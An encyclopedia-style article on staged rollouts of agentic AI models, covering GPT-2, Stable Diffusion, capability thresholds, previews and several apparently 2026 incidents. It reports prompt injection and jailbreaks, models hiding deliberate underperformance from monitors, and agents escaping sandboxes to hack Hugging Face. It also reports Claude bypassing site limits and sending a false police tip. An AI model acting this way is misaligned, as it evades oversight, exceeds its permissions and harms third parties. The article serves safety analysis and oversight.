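# Release cadence and staged rollout of agentic multimodal AI models

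## What a staged release is, and why agents changed it

A staged release, or staged rollout, introduces an AI model in steps, each of which adds users, regions, abilities or permissions. Developers have released some language and image models this way since 2019. They now usually do the same with agentic multimodal models, which take in images as well as text and act through tools such as a browser, a desktop or a code terminal. Companies sell these agents for shopping, office work and programming.

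### From answering to acting

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes and then run a short script that adds the price to a file of expenses. The agent's model receives a screenshot of the browser, the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and it outputs a single action, such as clicking at a point, typing text or scrolling down. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot back to the model. This loop repeats until the shoes are in the basket, the address form is filled in and the "Pay" button is on the screen. The agent uses the same kind of loop for the script, but the model writes a few lines of code, a terminal runs them, and the model receives the terminal's output, such as an error message, instead of a screenshot.

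A task like this can take dozens of turns, so small error rates matter. If each action had an independent 1% chance of going wrong and no error could be repaired, a fifty-action task would contain at least one error about 40% of the time. Agents do recover from many wrong clicks, so the real figure is lower, but the clicks that can't be undone remain a problem.

A chatbot can only describe how to buy a pair of shoes. A person has to act on its answer before anything happens, which provides a kind of check against bad answers. An agent can buy the shoes itself, so that check is gone unless the developer restores it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early browser agent, groups the resulting harms by whether the user, the model or the website is misaligned.

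An agent can carry out a malicious request that a chatbot could only answer with advice. OpenAI's report includes a sample request for Operator to order regulated chemicals for delivery to a home address, which Operator refused.

The model can also cause harm that nobody intended. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of email labels removed in bulk, a reminder to take medication with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and most of these harms are modest, but they came from ordinary requests, and a chatbot without access to the email account or the shop could not have caused them directly.

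Websites are the newest source of trouble. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It can work because the model receives both the user's request and the planted text as input, and has to infer which instructions to follow. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email with a subject line addressed to Operator told it to complete a survey. A real attacker would ask for something worse, such as a password or a payment. The user's own request is harmless in such cases, so a filter that checks only user requests won't detect the attack.

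Testers can look for these problems before release, but they can't reproduce all the conditions of real use. OpenAI gave Operator to outside red teamers, people who try to make a system do harm so that its developer can fix the faults. Because the agent had access to the live internet, the company advised them to avoid tasks that could hurt anyone. In some cases they built mock websites, databases and emails to attack instead. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore miss the worst real cases, and gave this as a reason to begin with a small group of users whom it could watch closely. This argument for starting small is stronger for agents than for chatbots. Much of a chatbot's bad behaviour is text, which a tester can elicit and read in a laboratory. But an agent's behaviour also depends on live websites, real accounts and strangers who stand to gain from an attack, which a laboratory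 can only imitate.

### What a developer can vary

The most familiar way to stage a release is to vary who may use the system. In a preview, a limited or self-selected group uses a system that the developer still calls unfinished. At general availability, any eligible customer can use it on standard terms. Developers also sort customers into access tiers by price, region or vetting, and each tier gets a particular set of abilities and safeguards. They may also open access in one country before another, though the reasons may be legal or commercial and have little to do with safety.

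Changing the product around a model changes the risk, even if the model stays the same. In March 2025, OpenAI began offering selected developers access to Operator's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. OpenAI identified three risks that this added. The model could now work outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might reach the customer's operating system. Developers could rewrite the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, which made it easier to bypass its refusals. And software can send far more requests than a person can, so spam or fraud could be carried out on a larger scale.

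Permissions are a separate control, and probably the most important one for agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its operator lets it do. In its example, an agent finds and repairs gaps in a company's data. The agent can do the whole job alone, but one of the repairs, re-running old data through the system, can corrupt other records or waste a great deal of computing. The operator therefore has a human supervisor approve consequential actions. A stricter setting would let the agent recommend repairs but leave people to make them. The operator can switch between these settings without retraining the model.

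Safeguards can also vary by user. Some developers run verified-access programs that give vetted people or organisations a version with fewer restrictions.

These levers concern what a developer makes available, which is not quite the same as what people can use. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two and assesses access by resourcing, usability and utility. An agent may be officially open to everyone but too expensive or too hard to set up for most people to use. The developer may then learn little from a preview among those who can use it about how everyone else will.

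A stage also needs a condition for moving past it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a framework for managing agents throughout their working life, combines staged rollout with restrictions proportional to risk. It calls for the system to pass tests, be actively monitored and have a rollback procedure. Who should set such conditions is open to dispute. Developers mostly set them now, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer its tiers.

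### What a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the most widely cited classification of release methods, arranges them in six levels from fully closed to fully open. The last column of the table follows from where the model runs.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | Google's Imagen, as of 2022 | Nothing to withdraw |
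| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 in 2019 | Depends on the form of each stage |
| Hosted | A website or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the customer's own software | GPT-3 at its first release | Yes |
| Downloadable | The model's weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

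Staged release is a slightly odd fit for this scale because it is a way of moving a model along the scale. GPT-2 began as a staged release, and Solaiman notes that it might count as downloadable today.

The most important distinction is between hosted or API access and downloadable weights. With hosted or API access, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can log requests, limit their rate, add a filter overnight, ban an account or switch the model off. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer can restrict downloads to approved people, but Solaiman points out that it cannot fully monitor whether they share the files, and that users can more easily remove safety controls from a downloaded model. Licence terms offer little protection once the weights are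 public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which their licence prohibited, as a sign of this.

An agent's developer can therefore run a stage as a reversible experiment only while the model stays hosted. Even then, withdrawing the model stops future actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as sending an email.

### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

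The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that could only generate text. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* but said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. OpenAI added the term to the post in an update that May, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time.

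OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It also shared the larger versions early with selected partners. A group at Cornell University studied how readily people believe the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model.

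In the Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of strong evidence is equally consistent with the staged release having worked and with few criminals having found the model useful.

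By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence partly to give the community a test case of a full staged release. OpenAI staged the release by model size, so each step made a larger, more capable model permanently public. The developer of a hosted agent can instead keep the same model and expand what it is allowed to do.

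Stable Diffusion, an image generator, showed how a staged release can fail once outsiders have copies of the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022 opened the first stage to researchers, who could download the weights after approval. ActuIA, a French AI news site, put their number at about 1,000. More than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day on a hosted version. The weights leaked before the public release. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that users of the forum 4chan reportedly used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The database dates the incident to 17 August, only a week after the announcement to researchers, so Solaiman's count presumably starts with the earlier hosted test.

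It is harder to say how much the leak changed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made the weights available to everyone on 22 August, with a safety classifier (a separate model that removes unwanted images) whose settings users could readily adjust. By the database's date, the leak made the weights public five days earlier than planned.

### The reasons for staging and the first objections

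There are three common reasons to stage a release. First, early harm is smaller while few people have the system. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, list gradual, monitored release as a measure developers can take for this reason, and add that it leaves more time to find faults. Second, the developer and outside experts can study each stage and fix what they find before the next. Third, everyone else has time to prepare. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000 to reproduce GPT-2, and thought the extra time was worth having.

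Howard was torn, though. The people most likely to run a serious disinformation campaign, such as foreign governments, could easily spend $100,000, while those who might build defences often could not. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and poorly funded academics and did little to stop malicious replication.

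The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to the secrecy in February 2019. It pointed out that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academic researchers, and had listed risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF also rejected the comparison with computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, because fake news has no vendor and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure. The staged plan OpenAI set out in May only partly addressed the complaint about dates, and OpenAI still chose the early partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering finding.

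Howard reported that many academics saw the affair as a way to generate media hype by presenting an ordinary advance as too dangerous to share. Announcing that a model is restricted brings a developer attention whatever its motives, so the charge is hard to prove or refute.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI should publish GPT-2, at most after a short delay with a fixed end date. He thought society should restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but could make deceptive ones, such as photo editing, less harmful by making them familiar. People who know that photographs can be faked stop trusting them blindly, and Zhang considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, nor people so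 reliant on social media for the truth. Whichever side was right about text, Zhang's remedy depends on readers being sceptical, so it offers much less protection once an agent has sent an email or paid a bill.

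## Tests, capability thresholds and internal use before release

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no written rule for deciding which models were too dangerous to release. The largest developers now have such rules, which rely heavily on capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance by the developer, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that block or limit harm, such as refusals, filters and account bans.

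### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

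No single test can show whether a model meets a capability threshold, so developers run narrower tests and make a judgement from the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, gives an example from biology. A model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as a warning level.

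GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63% on that test. Its safety training had led it to refuse many of the questions, so OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid mistaking refusals for a lack of knowledge. This raised the score to 90%. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards.

A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one, because better prompts, more tools or more time might have revealed an ability that the testers missed. Developers therefore often apply safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the successor to its browser agent Operator, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took a similar precaution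 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The company that wants to sell a model also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who then decide. The public gets only a summary of the report, because the full version could help attackers. Outside testers contribute evidence but have no veto.

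### Three frameworks compared

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Under the version in force when OpenAI launched Operator, the company scored each model after safeguards on a scale from low to critical. It could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and develop it further only if it scored high or below. Good safeguards could lower a model's score under that version too, but its cut-offs were firmer, and the newer version makes the judgement about safeguards more open-ended.

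Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest promise, which was to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran the company's ability to manage them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise. The revised policy separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but a threshold that loosens under competition gives the least protection when competition is strongest and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

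Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework provides for early-warning tests, to give the company time to respond before a model reaches a level, and for a safety review before public launch. In September 2025 Google extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for automating AI research. The concern is that, even before release, such a model could do serious damage inside the company or speed up the development of more dangerous models.

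All three frameworks leave a good deal to judgement and depend on the developer to apply them to itself. They differ most in what they require before launch, which mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026.

### Testing a model that acts

Early agents used screens so poorly that it was hard to measure how dangerous the underlying model might be. In January 2025 OpenAI adapted two of its existing tests to Operator. In one, the agent had to use biological design tools, databases and suppliers through a browser, and it succeeded on 1% of the tasks. On one task, Operator found the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time, because it was reading long DNA sequences from screenshots.

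OpenAI's other test measured whether Operator could acquire money and computing power by itself. The agent registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, but it never completed the two main tasks that depended on code and a terminal. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on. OpenAI attributed many of these failures to the agent's use of screenshots and a cursor, and rated both risks as low.

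ChatGPT agent, released six months after Operator, came with a terminal. It also had a newer model and connections to services such as Google Drive, so the terminal was not the only reason its biology rating rose to High. But Operator's low rating had depended partly on its lack of a terminal, which OpenAI could add by changing the product. An agent's rating is therefore valid only for the tools it had during the test.

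Red teaming also had limits. OpenAI's staff first attacked a version of Operator with no safeguards, ready to intervene before it did real damage. Red teamers from twenty countries then attacked a version with some safeguards. They were not allowed to cause real harm, and OpenAI gave this restriction as a reason for its limited preview.

Developers have since added tests of what an agent does when it could overstep. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included safety tests for computer use and coding, as well as the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model behaved as its developer intended. By 2026 Anthropic was measuring how often a coding agent took destructive actions. In one test, testers wrote the beginning of the model's response and watched how it continued. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives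 rates of destructive actions of 18–25% for that model and 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI ran a wider set of these tests on Astra. It placed the model in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software, gave it ambiguous instructions, and made sure each task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. Astra still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. That is a concern for an agent with a customer's payment details, although OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult and the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

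Prompt injection results depend heavily on how one counts. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions on average. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that 8.5% of attacks on Astra would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. Real attackers can also try more than once, so Gray Swan's estimate is probably more useful.

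OpenAI also tested the models on 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model redid the final turn of each task while another model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and 73 of Sol's. This is better evidence than an artificial scenario, but Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

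### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the day before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It had also told the White House that it would delay the release.

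OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that OpenAI had restarted the run on 28 August and now believed Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

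Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. It is hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the threshold. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July. In September, OpenAI said that the two-week pause came after that incident and that it used the time to secure its training systems. But in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

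The evidence for the Critical rating came partly from standard tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this set too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

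OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but couldn't offer any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

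Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company has described successful attacks on only two. The rating therefore looks cautious, which seems right, because rating the model too low could have let attackers use these abilities with weaker safeguards in place.

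OpenAI's safeguards had to guard against both malicious users and the model itself. Against malicious users, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers to flag or block harmful content, and applied stricter refusals to suspicious accounts. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get Astra to help with attacks, which it then tried to block. Even with these safeguards, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

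OpenAI addressed the model's own behaviour with further training and a monitor that can pause a task. It tested the training with a honeypot, a tempting target that the agent has no permission to touch. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding system. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none.

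Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot but did worse in a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's behaviour depended on its frequent suspicion that the exercise was simulated.

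Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A more basic problem for capability thresholds is that a test only measures ability if the model tries. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions in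 these tests and may never do this unprompted, but a low score from a future model will be harder to trust.

### Internal use as the first stage of deployment

A model starts to act on real systems well before its release. Developers run it as an agent during training, test it and let their staff use it for programming. This is in effect the first stage of deployment, and until 2026 it often had weaker safeguards than the public stages.

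In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never intended to release. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can reach, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, from 8 July, agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, where they looked for material to help solve their test problems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

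Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

OpenAI had received plenty of warnings. In May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed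 the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research but limited it to 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the earlier warnings, which are probably the most important part for understanding why nobody stopped it.

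OpenAI shut down the research model and the hacking test, and isolated its training and testing systems more strictly from the internet. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. It found three incidents involving three models. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In one case, a fault in a third party's test environment had left internet access open.

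The models may have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. To test this, Anthropic later edited one of the records to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models were only trying to solve their exercises, and thought it unlikely in ordinary use.

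Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* later reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic paused some training after weakening its formal promise to do so, while OpenAI paused under a framework that required it to act. With only two cases, it's hard to say how much the written rules mattered.

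Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests for escapes and configuration faults.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how the model submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect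 and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). A drawback of the cutoff is that agents will first use the live web later, when Anthropic has less control over what they do.

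### Whether release rules come too late

Rules that begin at public launch come too late for agents. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no launch review would have covered it. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had rated Sol one level lower. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time, which were stronger than those on its internal agents, would have prevented the attack.

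Developers can't apply their public safeguards to every internal test. If a filter blocks a model's hacking attempts, the developer learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around the filter. Tests with the safeguards off need a stronger sandbox and closer supervision. These precautions cost money and slow research, including safety research, which is why OpenAI moved its safety work to the new secure systems first.

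Launch rules are still useful because most of the risk of deliberate misuse arrives with release. A few hundred employees are much less likely to include a criminal than several million customers are. Internal use carries more of the risk of accidents, and capability thresholds are a poor guide to those. Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, needed no dangerous ability to send a false tip to the police, only a web form and an internet connection. Rules for internal use should therefore depend on what an agent can access as well as how capable it is.

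Developers have also started to stage their internal use of new models. OpenAI now requires a new model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. It restricted Astra's use at first, then made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Axios reported that Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

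These steps would not have helped much on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff already had an alert and had traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most serious alerts, so the safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

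## Preview periods for browser and coding agents

The first outsiders to use a new agent are usually preview users, who may be a thousand invited subscribers or anyone who signs up. Developers want them to find faults, but a preview also shows a company what customers want, rations computing power and helps sell expensive subscriptions. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these purposes determined the pace of a rollout.

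### What "preview" commits a developer to

Calling a model a "preview" commits its developer to very little. Microsoft, which offers other companies' models in its office software, classes models as experimental, preview or generally available. It warns that a preview model may change or disappear without notice, that its speed and quality may vary, and that customers shouldn't use it for work their business depends on. It says a generally available model comes with "established reliability, support, and performance". These terms of service don't oblige the provider to cap the number of users, report what goes wrong or meet a safety standard before the preview ends.

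To use some preview models in Microsoft's software, customers must let the model's developer store their prompts and responses, possibly outside their region. Claude Fable 5 is one of these models, and Microsoft leaves it off until a customer's administrator opts in.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) used "preview" in a similar way, explaining that a research preview "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". Anthropic took its browser agent through a research preview, then a beta that was in effect a much larger preview, and then general availability.

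The preview label is also a poor guide to how many people are exposed to an agent's faults. Google launched its coding tool Antigravity as a preview in November 2025, but anyone with a personal Google account could use it for free. Meta released Muse, a personal agent, without a preview label and offered it to every adult in the United States from the first day.

### The order in which agents reached users

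The table lists the main steps for each product. After the first step, each entry also gives the number of days since the previous one.

| Product | First outside users | Later steps | Stated condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser and computer agents** | | | |
| Claude's computer use | 22 October 2024: any developer, through the API | 26 August 2025: a consumer version, Claude for Chrome (308) | – |
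| Google's Project Mariner | 11 December 2024: selected testers | 20 May 2025: US subscribers at $250 a month (160); 7 October: developers, through the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model (140); 28 January 2026: US subscribers to two paid plans, through Chrome's auto browse (113) | – |
| Operator | 23 January 2025: US Pro subscribers | 11 March: selected API developers (47); 23 May: new model (73); 17 July: ChatGPT agent takes its place (55) | Confidence in safety and usability "at scale" |
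| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025: Pro, then Plus and Team within days, but not in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland | Enterprise and Education planned for the following weeks | – |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | 16 September: 10,000 (21); 29 September: rest of the waitlist (13); 24 November: all Max subscribers (56); 18 December: all paid plans (24); 26 August 2026: general availability (251) | Attack success rates "much closer to zero" |
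| Muse | 8 September 2026: any adult in the US | 18 September: Canada (10) | – |
| Dots | 29 September 2026: Pro and Business Premium, but not Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | By 20 November: test on the Plus plan (52); 2 December: all Plus subscribers, and Europe (12) | Cheaper computing |
| **Coding and desktop agents** | | | |
| Google's Jules | 11 December 2024: selected testers | 20 May 2025: public beta (160); 6 August: end of beta (78) | – |
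| Claude Code | 24 February 2025: limited research preview | 22 May: general availability (87) | – |
| Codex | 16 May 2025: Pro, Team and Enterprise | 3 June: Plus (18); 6 October: general availability (125) | – |
| Antigravity | 18 November 2025: any individual, free | Open from the start | – |
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026: Max subscribers with a Mac | 16 January: Pro (4) | – |

Some of these dates have more to do with conferences than with test results. Google opened both Mariner and Jules to a wider public on 20 May 2025, the first day of its annual developer conference. OpenAI made Codex generally available at its own conference that October, and launched Dots at the next one. A company could still pull a product from the programme if the tests went badly, but it would have to do so under a fixed deadline and a good deal of publicity.

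### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first released Operator to US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. It planned to add the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale", but didn't explain how it would measure that confidence.

Operator never reached those customers under its own name. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). The new version had extra training on when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation. It also inherited o3's coding ability, although OpenAI gave it no terminal. The version for API customers stayed on the older model, so from then on the two groups of early users were testing different agents, and OpenAI might not have learned much about one agent from the other's mistakes.

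ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator in July, 175 days after Operator's launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the new agent's terminal, other new tools and wider audience made it riskier overall than Operator, but rolled it out much faster. Pro subscribers got it by the end of the first day, and Plus and Team subscribers got it over the next few days.

OpenAI could reasonably regard Operator's six months as a long preview for its successor, ChatGPT agent, since the browser was much the same and the company reported that it had strengthened Operator's controls. But Operator had no terminal, so its users couldn't reveal much about the risks of adding one. The most specific lesson from the preview in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is that many of the tasks people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, OpenAI's tool for compiling long reports. That is worth learning, but it concerns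 usefulness and doesn't help much in deciding whether the next version is safe.

### Claude for Chrome and the cap on users

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a browser extension preview limited to 1,000 Max plan subscribers, who had to join a waitlist. The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Like OpenAI with Operator, it argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce real use.

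Asking people with sensitive set-ups not to join a pilot reduces the harm the pilot can do. But the developer then learns least about these users, who have the most to lose and will start using the agent later.

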